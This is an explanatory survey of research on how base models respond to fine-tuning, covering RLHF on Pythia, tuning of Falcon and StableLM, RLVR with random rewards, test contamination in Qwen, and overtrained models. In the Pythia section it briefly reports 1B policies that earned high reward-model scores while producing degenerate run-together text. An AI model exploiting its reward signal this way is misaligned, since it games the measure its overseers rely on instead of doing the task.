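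Huang and colleagues first used SFT to train each model on 116,722 posts with human-written summaries. They then started a reward model from each tuned model and trained it on 92,858 human comparisons. In the PPO stage, each model generated a million summaries, which took between eight and nine passes through the posts. Huang and colleagues used the same learning rate throughout, whereas OpenAI had searched for the best one at each stage.

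| Pythia size | Reward model agrees with people | Reward model agrees with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 62.8% | about 40% |
| 2.8B | 66.9% | 72.6% |
| 6.9B | 68.9% | 76.7% |

GPT-3.5 judged the finished models' summaries against human-written ones. The win rate rose with model size, reaching nearly 80 percent for the best 6.9B model. The 2.8B and 6.9B models also beat the 1.3B model that OpenAI had released from its original experiment.

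Two of the four 1B runs won less than 20 percent of the time, even though their total reward was higher, even after the KL penalty. Their KL divergences were about 50 and 85, which subtracted 2.5 and 4.25 points from the reward at the penalty strength used (β = 0.05), so the reward model must have scored their summaries very highly. But the models had started running words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". Training only one 1B model could easily have led to the wrong conclusion about that size.

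The increase in win rate has more than one cause. Each Pythia model was trained with a reward model of its own size, so a larger model had a better reward model as well as being more capable itself. OpenAI had avoided this problem with InstructGPT by using one reward model for all sizes. The 1B reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 less often than chance, which may explain much of the problem at that size.

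PPO also made the summaries longer, and GPT-3.5 may rate longer ones higher, so Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar length. PPO still beat SFT at every length.

### Details that decide whether training works

Huang and colleagues list more than 20 details of their program, including how it handles the token that marks the end of a text. Programs fill out short texts to a common length with a padding token, which training ignores. Many programmers use the end-of-text token as padding. Training then also ignores the real end of each summary, so the model never learns to stop and often keeps writing.

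A missing end token also causes trouble in the PPO stage, because the reward model is trained to score a summary only at its end token and its output anywhere else is meaningless. Huang and colleagues therefore give a fixed score of −1 to any summary that reaches the length limit without an end token. They had already shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero, which puts −1 below the average human summary.

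Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, has to be off. PPO compares each token's probability before and after an update, and dropout would make that ratio vary at random even if the model had not changed. This randomness would also make the KL penalty unreliable. The team also started the value model from the reward model, which makes the first updates more useful because the value model doesn't have to learn to predict scores from scratch.

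They trained DPO models on the same comparisons in the same order. At all three sizes, the rewards implied by DPO predicted people's choices less accurately than the separate reward models did. One possible reason is that a reward model can change a score through its last layer alone, while DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens. This may partly explain why Meta kept a reward model for choosing training data after switching to DPO.

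### Why a weak base model suited this research

Pythia was well behind the best open models by 2024, but that mattered little here. Its sizes share one recipe, so they can be compared directly, and they are small enough for a research group to repeat every run four times. Even a weak model can write a short summary, and a judge can compare two summaries much more easily than two long programs. However, the results cover only one narrow task and no model larger than 6.9 billion parameters.

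Huang and colleagues also compared the tokens the tuned models chose with the base model's predictions. Most were the tokens untuned Pythia ranked first, and the differences were mostly at the beginning and the end. They concluded that the ability to summarise arguably comes mostly from pretraining. However, this comparison may understate the effect of tuning, because the base model's predictions continue a summary that the tuned model has already begun. When the 1B base model wrote its own response to one post about a relationship, it repeated the post's title as a question and then gave rambling advice.

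In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derived the highest average reward that any method can reach within a given KL divergence of the starting model. PPO, GRPO and DPO all fell well short of this limit on a summarisation task and a safety task, while sampling several answers and keeping the best came close. The limit depends only on the starting model and the reward, so a disappointing result after PPO doesn't by itself show that the base model was poor.

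### Falcon's chat models

TII tuned its first Falcon models on little data. According to TII's *Falcon-40B-Instruct*, the 40B version was trained on 150 million tokens from Baize, a set of conversations that ChatGPT generated by talking to itself, with 5 percent RefinedWeb text mixed in. This was less than a five-thousandth of the text used to pretrain Falcon-40B. TII probably added the web text to preserve the model's existing skills, as OpenAI did when it mixed GPT-3's pretraining data into InstructGPT's training.

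TII's *Model Card for Falcon-7B-Instruct* describes a similar mixture of instruction and chat datasets. Falcon-180B-Chat also learned from instructions and conversations, according to *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024). TII mentions no preference training for the two smaller models. It advised people building their own chatbot to start from the base Falcon-40B, because a model already tuned on instructions might be a worse starting point.

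### Falcon-H1R

Tuning had grown considerably by the time of TII's January 2026 reasoning model. Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Falcon-H1R*, started from the 7-billion-parameter base version of Falcon-H1. They ran SFT on 3.1 million examples of up to 48,000 tokens each, going through the data three times. Most examples were long worked solutions written by a stronger model. Training on twelve different solutions to each problem worked better than training on four, especially for hard problems. Mixing solutions from several teacher models made the results worse, perhaps because their styles of reasoning conflicted.

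The next stage was RLVR with GRPO. Chaabane and colleagues first had the SFT model attempt each problem eight times. They removed the problems it solved every time and kept only some of those it never solved. During training, the model wrote 16 answers to each problem. As Meta had done for Llama 4 Behemoth, the team dropped any problem whose answers all scored the same, and drew a replacement. The team used no KL penalty because it wanted the model to explore beyond what it had learned in SFT.

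The table gives the percentage of correct answers on AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition), LiveCodeBench (programming) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science).

| Training | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 79.6 | 64.6 | 60.4 |
| SFT, then mathematics | 83.1 | 68.6 | 61.3 |
| SFT, then code | 79.2 | 70.8 | 59.7 |
| SFT, then science | 77.7 | 63.7 | 60.9 |
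| SFT, then mathematics, then code | 82.1 | 69.6 | 62.2 |
| SFT, then mathematics and code together | 79.7 | 67.1 | 61.4 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone also improved programming by 4 points, and TII chose this approach for the final model. Training on code helped only with code. Training on science did not help, possibly because another language model graded the answers unreliably. The differences on GPQA-Diamond are too small to mean much, particularly since the team reports the best result from each run. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the 3.5-point gain is about one more problem solved.

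Chaabane and colleagues say that SFT produced most of the improvement in reasoning, but they don't give the base model's scores on these tests, so its size is unclear. They also found that after reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model could solve many programming problems that the SFT model had failed to solve. The model may have gained a new ability, but the SFT model had only a handful of attempts at each problem and might have solved them with more.

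Correcting how the loss was averaged had a larger effect on Falcon-H1R than reinforcement learning did. The model was trained on 256 GPUs, some of which received long solutions while others received short replies. Averaging the loss on each GPU separately gave tokens in short replies too much weight. When the team weighted all tokens equally, accuracy on AIME 2025 was 4 to 10 percent higher throughout the part of SFT they compared. Two groups could therefore tune the same base model on the same data and get quite different results.

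### StableVicuna and the first StableLM

Stability AI released the first StableLM models in April 2023, along with versions tuned by SFT on public datasets such as those used for Alpaca and Dolly. At the end of the month it announced StableVicuna, which is based on LLaMA, although people often mistake it for a tuned StableLM. Stability AI started from Vicuna, the version of LLaMA-13B that LMSYS had tuned on ChatGPT conversations, and added another round of SFT, a reward model and PPO.

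The SFT data combined OpenAssistant's conversations and Alpaca's examples with 437,605 prompts and answers generated by GPT-3.5. The reward model was trained on about 517,000 preferences. Two thirds came from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset of online answers ranked by readers' votes. Most of the rest were comparisons published by Anthropic, and 7,213 came from OpenAssistant.

Stability AI called StableVicuna the first large-scale open-source chatbot trained with RLHF, but its use of LLaMA limited how open it could be. According to CarperAI's *StableVicuna-13B*, the published file contained only the differences from LLaMA's weights, so users had to get the original weights from Meta and add the two together. Because StableVicuna was built on LLaMA, its performance is not evidence of how well StableLM works as a base model.

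### StableLM 2

Stability AI applied preference training to its own base model, StableLM 2 1.6B, released in January 2024. Bellagente and colleagues first used SFT on public datasets, in which nearly half the examples were mathematics problems, and then DPO on up to 76,000 pairs of answers. Most pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by GPT-4, so the preferences came largely from a model rather than from people. The team dropped ties and any pair whose better answer had scored below 8 out of 10.

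After DPO, the model still lacked information about who had made it and what its limits were. Bellagente and colleagues used the base model to generate 10,000 opening messages to a chatbot. They generated good replies by giving the model examples that contained correct information about itself, and bad replies by leaving out the examples. In a last round of training, they put the usual marker for the assistant's turn before the good replies and a different marker before the bad ones, so that the model would learn to tell them apart.

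The table gives scores in percent before and after all three steps. ARC is a set of school science questions, and WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

| Test | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| HellaSwag | 70.5 | 69.3 |
| MMLU | 38.9 | 41.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 36.8 | 45.6 |
| WinoGrande | 64.6 | 63.6 |
| GSM8K | 17.4 | 34.8 |
| Average | 45.3 | 49.7 |

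Almost all of the gain comes from TruthfulQA and GSM8K. The average of the other four tests rose only from 54.3 to 54.5. The GSM8K score doubled, which is not surprising because its school mathematics problems are much like those that made up nearly half the SFT data. Bellagente and colleagues don't report scores after each step, so we can't tell how much DPO added. The tuning data was in English, but average scores in the model's six other languages also rose slightly, a much weaker transfer across languages than BLOOMZ had shown.

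On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10, tuned StableLM 2 got 5.42 and Falcon-40B-Instruct got 5.17. Falcon-40B has about 24 times as many parameters and took about twelve times as much compute to pretrain, so StableLM 2 is unlikely to have had the better base model. StableLM 2 had far more tuning data, some of which reflected the preferences of GPT-4, the judge. Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta tuned on human comparisons it had collected, scored 6.86.

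## Experiments that apply one tuning method to different base models

In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) compared four open base models of about 7 billion parameters: Pythia, LLaMA, Llama 2 and OPT, which Meta had released in 2022 as an open counterpart to GPT-3. They ran SFT on each model with the same mix of seven public datasets, including the human-written examples from Databricks and OpenAssistant and the ChatGPT conversations from ShareGPT.

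The table gives scores after tuning, in percent. AlpacaEval is the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of text-davinci-003, the OpenAI model that wrote Alpaca's examples. The average also includes scores on a set of hard reasoning tasks and a reading test in 11 languages.

| Base model | Training tokens | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval (pass@10) | AlpacaEval | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
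| OPT 6.7B | 180B | 32.6 | 13.5 | 8.9 | 25.9 | 22.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 300B | 34.8 | 16.0 | 20.9 | 23.5 | 26.2 |
| LLaMA 7B | 1.0T | 44.8 | 25.0 | 29.1 | 48.6 | 38.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.0T | 49.2 | 37.0 | 33.9 | 57.3 | 45.7 |

The average rises with the number of training tokens, and Llama 2's average is twice OPT's. Wang and colleagues conclude that models pretrained on more text, or possibly better text, make better starting points. The number of tokens probably isn't the whole explanation. Pythia scored more than twice as high as OPT on HumanEval with less than twice as many tokens, probably because the Pile contains a lot of code. LLaMA and Llama 2 are the cleanest comparison because Meta kept most of the design and doubled the amount of text, but it also changed the mix.

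With the same tuning, LLaMA 13B averaged 45.2, about the same as Llama 2 7B. In this test, switching from LLaMA to Llama 2 raised the average about as much as doubling LLaMA's size.

Tuning data mattered nearly as much as the base model in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, although they call the base model "paramount". When they tuned LLaMA 13B on twelve datasets separately, the average score ranged from 20.9 to 42.0, a difference of 21 points, compared with 23.5 points between OPT and Llama 2. Both ranges include weak options, since some of the datasets were poor choices for a general assistant and OPT was an outdated base model by 2023.

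A base model's score before tuning also sometimes predicted its score afterwards poorly. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, LLaMA 7B scored 10 percent before tuning and Llama 2 7B scored 12. The same tuning raised LLaMA to 25 percent and Llama 2 to 37. But on MMLU, tuning reduced Llama 2's lead from 10 points to 4.

### Reinforcement learning applied directly to base models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a base model could learn to write long chains of reasoning without any SFT. It produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to its DeepSeek-V3 base model, with rewards for correct answers and for following a simple format. R1-Zero's solutions were often hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek started with a small SFT stage when it trained the better-known R1. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) credits R1 with popularising RLVR.

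Researchers call the R1-Zero method "zero RL", which *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as RLVR on a base model with no SFT beforehand. Zero RL suits comparisons between base models because the models aren't trained on example answers between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

In SimpleRL-Zoo (2025), Zeng and colleagues applied zero RL to ten base models from the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen families, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Most of them improved, but Zhang and colleagues note that training differed between models and that the results depended on each model's initial abilities and the difficulty of the problems.

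A model learns little from GRPO on problems it always fails, so Zeng and colleagues gave weaker models easier problems. This helped those models learn, but it also meant that the training recipe differed slightly between models.

### Random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that some base models improve even when the rewards are unrelated to correctness. They applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a Qwen base model with extra pretraining on mathematics, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model scored 49.4 percent before this training. The table shows its gain in percentage points from each kind of reward.

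| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the original model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (each answer had a 50 percent chance) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

A random reward carries no information about which answers are right. Gupta and Joshi describe a simple way to measure how much information a checker provides. If it accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones, then

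average reward for a right answer − average reward for a wrong answer = 1 − a − b

A perfect checker scores 1. A checker that guesses at random scores 0, because it accepts half of the wrong answers and rejects half of the right ones, so in theory the model should drift without learning.

Qwen2.5-7B, which has no special mathematical pretraining, also improved when Shao and colleagues rewarded wrong answers. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little from the random, wrong-answer and format rewards, and some got worse. Both OLMo 2 models tested improved substantially only with rewards for correct answers.

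Families also differ in how well they tolerate a checker that is often wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that reversed the rewards for 40 percent of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0 percent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 percent when the rewards were accurate. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when only 30 percent were reversed, although the formula gives 0.4 at that rate, which predicts slower learning but not collapse.

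These results cast doubt on much other research, because many groups had tested new RLVR methods only on Qwen. Shao and colleagues retested two of these methods on ten models. One uses the model's own most common answer as the reward, and the other trains on a single problem. Both worked on the Qwen models but rarely on the others.

### How large the gain was

Part of the 21.4-point gain probably reflects a starting score that was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make this objection to several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. They argue that training should at least beat what a model can do with a standard prompt or a few worked examples. Graphcore Research's short summary of the dispute, also titled *Spurious Rewards*, lists an alternative starting score of 64.3 percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Relative to that score, random rewards added about 6.5 points and correct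 rewards about 14.

Shao and colleagues had found that the model was very sensitive to its prompt. In a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, they report that an irrelevant prompt improved its MATH-500 result by 19.4 percent over the default prompt. If meaningless text in the prompt can help nearly as much as random rewards, training on those rewards may mostly have moved the model away from poor default behavior. This doesn't explain why Llama and OLMo 2 didn't benefit in the same way.

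### Amplified habits

Shao and colleagues think random rewards strengthen habits a model already has, which helps only if those habits are good. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 percent of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. It was right 60.9 percent of the time with code and 28.0 percent without. (One table in the paper gives 35.0 for answers without code, but only 28.0 is consistent with the overall score of 49.4.) After training with random rewards, it used code in up to 95.6 percent of its answers.

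Across all reward types, 58 percent of the model's improvement came from problems where it switched from words to code. Among the other models, Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92 percent of its answers but did worse when it used code, and the Llama models and the OLMo 2 base model wrote almost no code.

Shao and colleagues tested whether code caused the improvement by making each model begin its answer with a statement that it would use Python. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.0 points without any training, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lost 21.6. They also repeated the training but withheld the reward from any answer containing Python. The format reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as they had expected, but the wrong-answer reward helped as much as before on MATH-500, so code explains only part of the improvement.

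A random reward should push a habit down as often as up, so something else has to favour the common habits. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, the limit on each update that GRPO takes from PPO. If the limit is 20 percent, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Likely tokens can therefore gain more probability in each update. Shao and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis in the first version of the paper and made it their main explanation in a February 2026 revision.

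Without clipping, random rewards no longer produced the steady rise in accuracy and use of code. However, further runs without clipping improved or worsened depending on the random seed. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems, because it shows that training was erratic without clipping but doesn't rule out improvement.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the explanation. They calculated an upper limit on the effect of clipping and concluded that the effect is too small to teach the model anything directly. In their analysis, clipping makes the model's answers less varied. They found that this alone doesn't improve accuracy, which makes sense because a model can also become more consistent in giving wrong answers.

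### Memorised test problems

Another possibility is that Qwen had seen MATH-500 in pretraining, and that training on any reward helped it recall the answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60 percent of each problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. It also gave the right answer to 53.6 percent of these incomplete problems. On problems published after Qwen2.5, it completed none exactly and answered 2 percent correctly.

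This is strong evidence that MATH-500 was in Qwen's pretraining data. It doesn't by itself show that memorization caused the gains from random rewards, so Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen and repeated the training on those. Correct rewards steadily improved the model. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly made the model worse.

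Shao and colleagues' own results also suggest this. On the 2024 AIME problems, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On the 2025 problems, which are newer than the models' training text, the substitute rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment does not seem to rule out Qwen's general mathematical ability as the cause, though they say it does. Long sums require accurate calculation but little choice of method, so a model that has merely switched to a better method may gain less on them than on competition problems.

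If Qwen had memorised the answers, its starting score of only 49.4 percent is odd. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for an explanation inside the model in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*. During training with wrong-answer rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B became better at predicting the MATH-500 answers but worse at predicting the text of the problem and solution as a whole. Llama and OLMo 2 became worse at both. Yan and colleagues then copied the trained Qwen model's internal activity into the original, one layer at a time, and traced the recovered answers mainly to layers 18 to 20. They could raise or lower the model's score on the contaminated test by strengthening or weakening particular neurons in those layers.

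The researchers conclude that training activated a pathway to answers the model had already memorised. Their evidence is partly circular, because they treated the questions that went from wrong to right as the memorised ones. But the difference from Llama and OLMo 2 is hard to explain otherwise, and two of the researchers work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen. They also found signs of the same contamination in the newer Qwen3-8B.

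### Model strength

Chen and colleagues report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models as well, and argue that contamination can't be the whole explanation. The Llama result matters more, since QwQ is built on Qwen. Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to the strength of the starting model. Random rewards do damage when they happen to favour a wrong answer over a right one. A strong model writes fewer wrong answers, so this happens less often.

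This explains why random rewards harm a strong model less, but it is less clear why they would improve one. Chen and colleagues also cite Oertell and others, who found that random rewards don't consistently improve reasoning and sometimes damage it. Oertell's group attributes the reported gains to details of the algorithm and how researchers measured the scores.

### Two OLMo checkpoints, identical answers and rewards

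*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested the strength explanation directly. It used two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of ordinary pretraining, after 3.9 trillion tokens, and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Each checkpoint wrote a set of answers to newly generated school mathematics problems. Mao and colleagues gave the answers random rewards and trained both checkpoints on both sets, with 16 runs for each combination. Within each set, both checkpoints learned from the same answers and rewards.

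| Checkpoint that wrote the answers | Checkpoint in training | Starting score | Average gain | Final score of best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Early mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

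The later checkpoint gained more from either set. Chen and colleagues' explanation can't account for this, because both checkpoints had the same number of wrong answers rewarded by accident. Memorised answers can't explain it either, since the problems were new. Something changed in the first 5 billion tokens of mid-training, a tiny fraction of the total, that made the model respond differently to the same training.

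The averages are more informative than the best runs. One run trained on coin tosses reached a surprisingly high final score of 80 percent, but it was the best of 16, and the average gain in that group was only 4.5 points. The later checkpoint was also better at the task from the start, so the experiment doesn't show whether its results came from that initial skill or from other changes made during mid-training.

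In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, one mid-training checkpoint's score rose from 20.5 percent to as much as 68.5 percent. When they removed the instruction too, it never scored above 23 percent. Evidently, a cue to the kind of answer expected was enough for the model to improve, even without solvable problems. This fits the idea of amplified habits fairly well, whether or not clipping amplifies them.

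They also compared random and correct rewards on checkpoints from across OLMo 2's training. A checkpoint from early in pretraining, after 34 billion tokens, gained almost nothing from either. At the end of pretraining, correct rewards added an average of 79.5 points and random rewards added 4.3. Early in mid-training, random rewards added 26.8 points on average, because four of the eight runs reached scores between 59 and 77.5 percent. That was the largest average gain from random rewards at any of the twelve mid-training checkpoints. Only three of them gained more than 10 points on average, and the worst lost 11.8. Since the effect varied this much, it isn't surprising that Shao and colleagues saw no such gains when they trained the finished OLMo 2.

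As with LLaMA and Llama 2 on GSM8K, scores before training did not always reveal large differences between models. Two OLMo checkpoints began at 3.5 percent, but after training with the same correct rewards, one reached 8.5 percent in its best run and the other reached 55 percent.

Gupta and Joshi regard the dispute over random rewards as open. The explanations don't exclude one another, and memorization probably explains much of Qwen's results on MATH-500 but not the OLMo results. It is clearer that a gain on one Qwen model and one familiar test is poor evidence that a tuning method will work on other models.

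### Starting from a base or an instruction-tuned version

When developers publish both the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of a model, others can start from either. Sivapiran and Uddin (2026), in *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, compared these starting points for five models, including Llama 3 8B and CodeLlama 7B, a version of Llama 2 for programming. They ran SFT on each and then either DPO or BoNBoN, which trains a model to imitate the best of several sampled answers. Some of the training data favoured working code, and some favoured readable, well-organised code.

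The base versions usually improved more. Llama 3 8B's scores for working code rose by 42 percent, but CodeLlama's fell by 40 percent, even though its scores for code quality rose by 75 percent. These relative changes look large partly because the base versions started low. Even after the extra training, the base versions remained worse than the versions their developers had already tuned.

Those instruction-tuned versions had less to gain from further training, which improved working code in only 51 percent of cases and code quality in 53 percent, with average relative gains of 4.9 and 10.6 percent. Sivapiran and Uddin's results favour the instruction-tuned version if the aim is the best final model. But that version had the benefit of the developer's tuning as well as theirs, so the comparison doesn't show which version would be better for a group with enough data to replace the developer's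 tuning.

An instruction-tuned model can still be a poor starting point for reinforcement learning. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to write formal models of business processes in an unusual format. Without SFT on that task first, Llama's score for correct syntax plateaued at 0.664, below the worst result with SFT. Its first attempts were all so far from the required format that ranking them provided almost no useful information for training.

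More SFT isn't always better preparation, though. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) applied the same 300 steps of GRPO to three versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano 4B: the unchanged model, one trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions, and one trained on written critiques. The imitation-trained version earned higher rewards during training but did no better than the unchanged model on new tasks. The critique-trained version did about 5 percent better than both, and it matched the unchanged model's best result after about 60 steps. The imitation examples came from the same tasks as the reinforcement learning, so the researchers suspect that the model learned patterns specific to those tasks, which GRPO then reinforced.

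Zhang and colleagues describe similar findings by other groups. A higher score after SFT doesn't reliably lead to a higher score after reinforcement learning, and too much SFT can make a model's answers too alike for GRPO to compare usefully. Better predictors of the score after reinforcement learning include pass@k with many attempts. Models that are already extensively tuned may also have little left to gain. Shao and colleagues found that nearly all their rewards produced minimal improvement in models already trained with reinforcement learning.

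### What a comparison between families can't separate

Qwen2.5-Math differs from Llama 3.1 in the amount of mathematical text in its training data, its use of model-written data, its tendency to write code and its exposure to test problems. Any of these differences could make RLVR improve its MATH-500 score more. Testing more model families doesn't necessarily show which difference matters, because each family has its own combination of them.

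A tuning method may also suit one model family better than another. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat format greatly lowered the base models' scores, so some of the apparent improvement from reinforcement learning came from the model adapting to the format. Sivapiran and Uddin found that Llama did better with DPO and the DeepSeek models with BoNBoN, so a study's ranking of these base models could depend on which method it used. Researchers could instead search for the best settings for each model, but the results would then depend partly on how thoroughly they searched.

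Comparisons within a family avoid many of these problems. Mao and colleagues' two OLMo checkpoints had the same design and size and shared almost all their training text. Researchers can also change the pretraining themselves. *OctoThinker* (2025) gave Llama models extra mathematical text before reinforcement learning.

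## Experiments that change the pretraining and keep the tuning fixed

### Extra mathematical text for Llama

*OctoThinker*, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, applied the same RLVR training to the base versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B. Qwen's correct answers gradually grew longer, and its scores rose on both easy and hard mathematics tests. Llama started to give its final answer immediately and then repeated itself until it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. It gained little on most tests and got worse on GSM8K.

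The team then mid-trained copies of Llama on different mixes of text, for 20 billion tokens each, and ran reinforcement learning on each copy. The quality of the mathematical web pages mattered a lot. Llama gained substantially from RLVR after training on the MegaMath-Web-Pro collection, but after training on FineMath-4plus it gained only slightly and still fell into repetition. The two copies had scored nearly the same before reinforcement learning.

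Long worked solutions improved the final results further but made reinforcement learning unstable, with sudden jumps in answer length and drops in accuracy. The team fixed this mainly by changing the tuning, using a more explicit prompt and raising the length limit in stages from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens.

For its final models, the team trained Llama on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web pages, and then on 20 billion tokens, 30 percent of which were questions and answers. It ran three versions of the second stage, with long solutions, short solutions or both. The 3B base model's average score on four mathematics tests rose from 10.6 percent to 21.7 percent after the first stage and to 23.5 percent after the second stage with long solutions. After reinforcement learning, the long-solution version did much better than the original Llama and about as well as Qwen2.5 3B.

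The mid-training left Llama's design unchanged, so this is good evidence that Llama's earlier failure came from its training text. The added text may have taught Llama the style of the test problems as well as more general reasoning. The team chose questions and answers that resembled the tests, and some came from collections built on GSM8K and MATH, the source of MATH-500. Comparing Llama with Qwen on MATH-500 is also awkward, because Qwen had probably seen those problems in pretraining.

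Scores before reinforcement learning were again poor predictors of scores afterwards. In a longer run, the checkpoints after 70 and 100 billion tokens of mid-training scored about the same, but the later one scored higher after RLVR. Among the final 3B models, the version with long solutions had the lowest average before reinforcement learning but slightly outperformed the others afterwards.

The team ran reinforcement learning only on models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Mid-training probably matters for frontier models too, but the gain would probably be smaller, because their developers already train them on plenty of mathematics and worked solutions.

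### Reinforcement learning from early checkpoints

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), Bansal, Mohri and colleagues asked how much pretraining a model needs before reinforcement learning works at all. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved checkpoints along the way, and applied GRPO directly to each. For comparison, they tuned the checkpoints with SFT alone and with SFT followed by GRPO.

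Reinforcement learning helped after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, raising the share of GSM8K problems that the model solved on the first try from about 2 to 18 percent. From 10 billion tokens onwards, reinforcement learning worked about as well without SFT as with it, even though the model without SFT saw no worked solutions during tuning. However, some runs that started from checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens failed to improve, and the reported scores exclude them.

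These results seem to conflict with those of Mao and colleagues, whose OLMo 2 checkpoint gained almost nothing from correct rewards after 34 billion tokens. The training text is a likely reason. Bansal and colleagues used a mix that was 20 percent high-quality mathematics and also included FLAN's instruction data. OLMo 2 gets text this rich in mathematics only in mid-training. The number of tokens alone is therefore a poor predictor of whether a model is ready for reinforcement learning.

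On the harder problems of MATH, applying GRPO directly worked less well than SFT. Bansal and colleagues pretrained a 4-billion-parameter model on the same text, and separately pretrained the 1-billion-parameter model with 10 billion extra tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning. The larger model scored higher before and after reinforcement learning, but its gain was no larger. The extra text substantially increased the small model's gain and brought it level with SFT.

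Bansal and colleagues also found that checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. They suggest using the initial pass@k as a low-compute test of whether reinforcement learning will help. But their plots compare it with the final score, which isn't the same as the gain, as the 4-billion-parameter model shows. Most of the points also come from successive checkpoints of the same few runs, where more pretraining would raise both scores anyway. Pass@k may still be a useful check on a single model in development, but this is weak evidence that it can rank base models from different families.

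Frontier models are pretrained on far more than 4 billion tokens, so the early threshold matters little to their developers. The result on harder problems is more relevant, because frontier models are also given tasks they rarely solve. It is unknown whether relevant text still helps more than extra parameters at frontier scale, since the largest model tested here had only 4 billion parameters.

### Longer pretraining and harder fine-tuning

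More pretraining doesn't always make a better starting point. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo-1B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The base model kept improving up to its last checkpoint, at 3 trillion tokens, but after tuning, that checkpoint did up to 3 percent worse on AlpacaEval and about 2 percent worse on the ARC science questions than the one at 2.3 trillion. It performed about as well as a tuned checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens.

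All these checkpoints came from one pretraining run, so they differed in learning rate as well as in training length. To separate the two, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, for different lengths of time and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise to the parameters. The longer a model had been pretrained, the more the same amount of noise damaged its predictions. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had a similar effect.

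They explain this with a much simpler network that learns the patterns in its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a pattern of strength σ removes σ² from the error. But noise in the parameters now distorts this pattern too, which adds 2dγ²σ to the error, where d is the width of the network and γ is the size of the noise. The net change is

(2dγ² − σ)σ

If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a pattern of strength 2 lowers the error by 3, while learning one of strength 0.3 raises it by 0.06. Pretraining therefore helps at first, but beyond some point each new pattern adds more error than it removes once noise disturbs the network. Real language models are far more complicated, so the formula can't be used to find that point for them.

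Developers can reduce the damage by fine-tuning with a lower learning rate, but the model may then learn the new task less well. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned a 30-million-parameter model on six tasks, using the best learning rate for each. Even then, extending pretraining far enough made the fine-tuned model worse at predicting ordinary web text for four of the tasks, and worse at the task itself for two.

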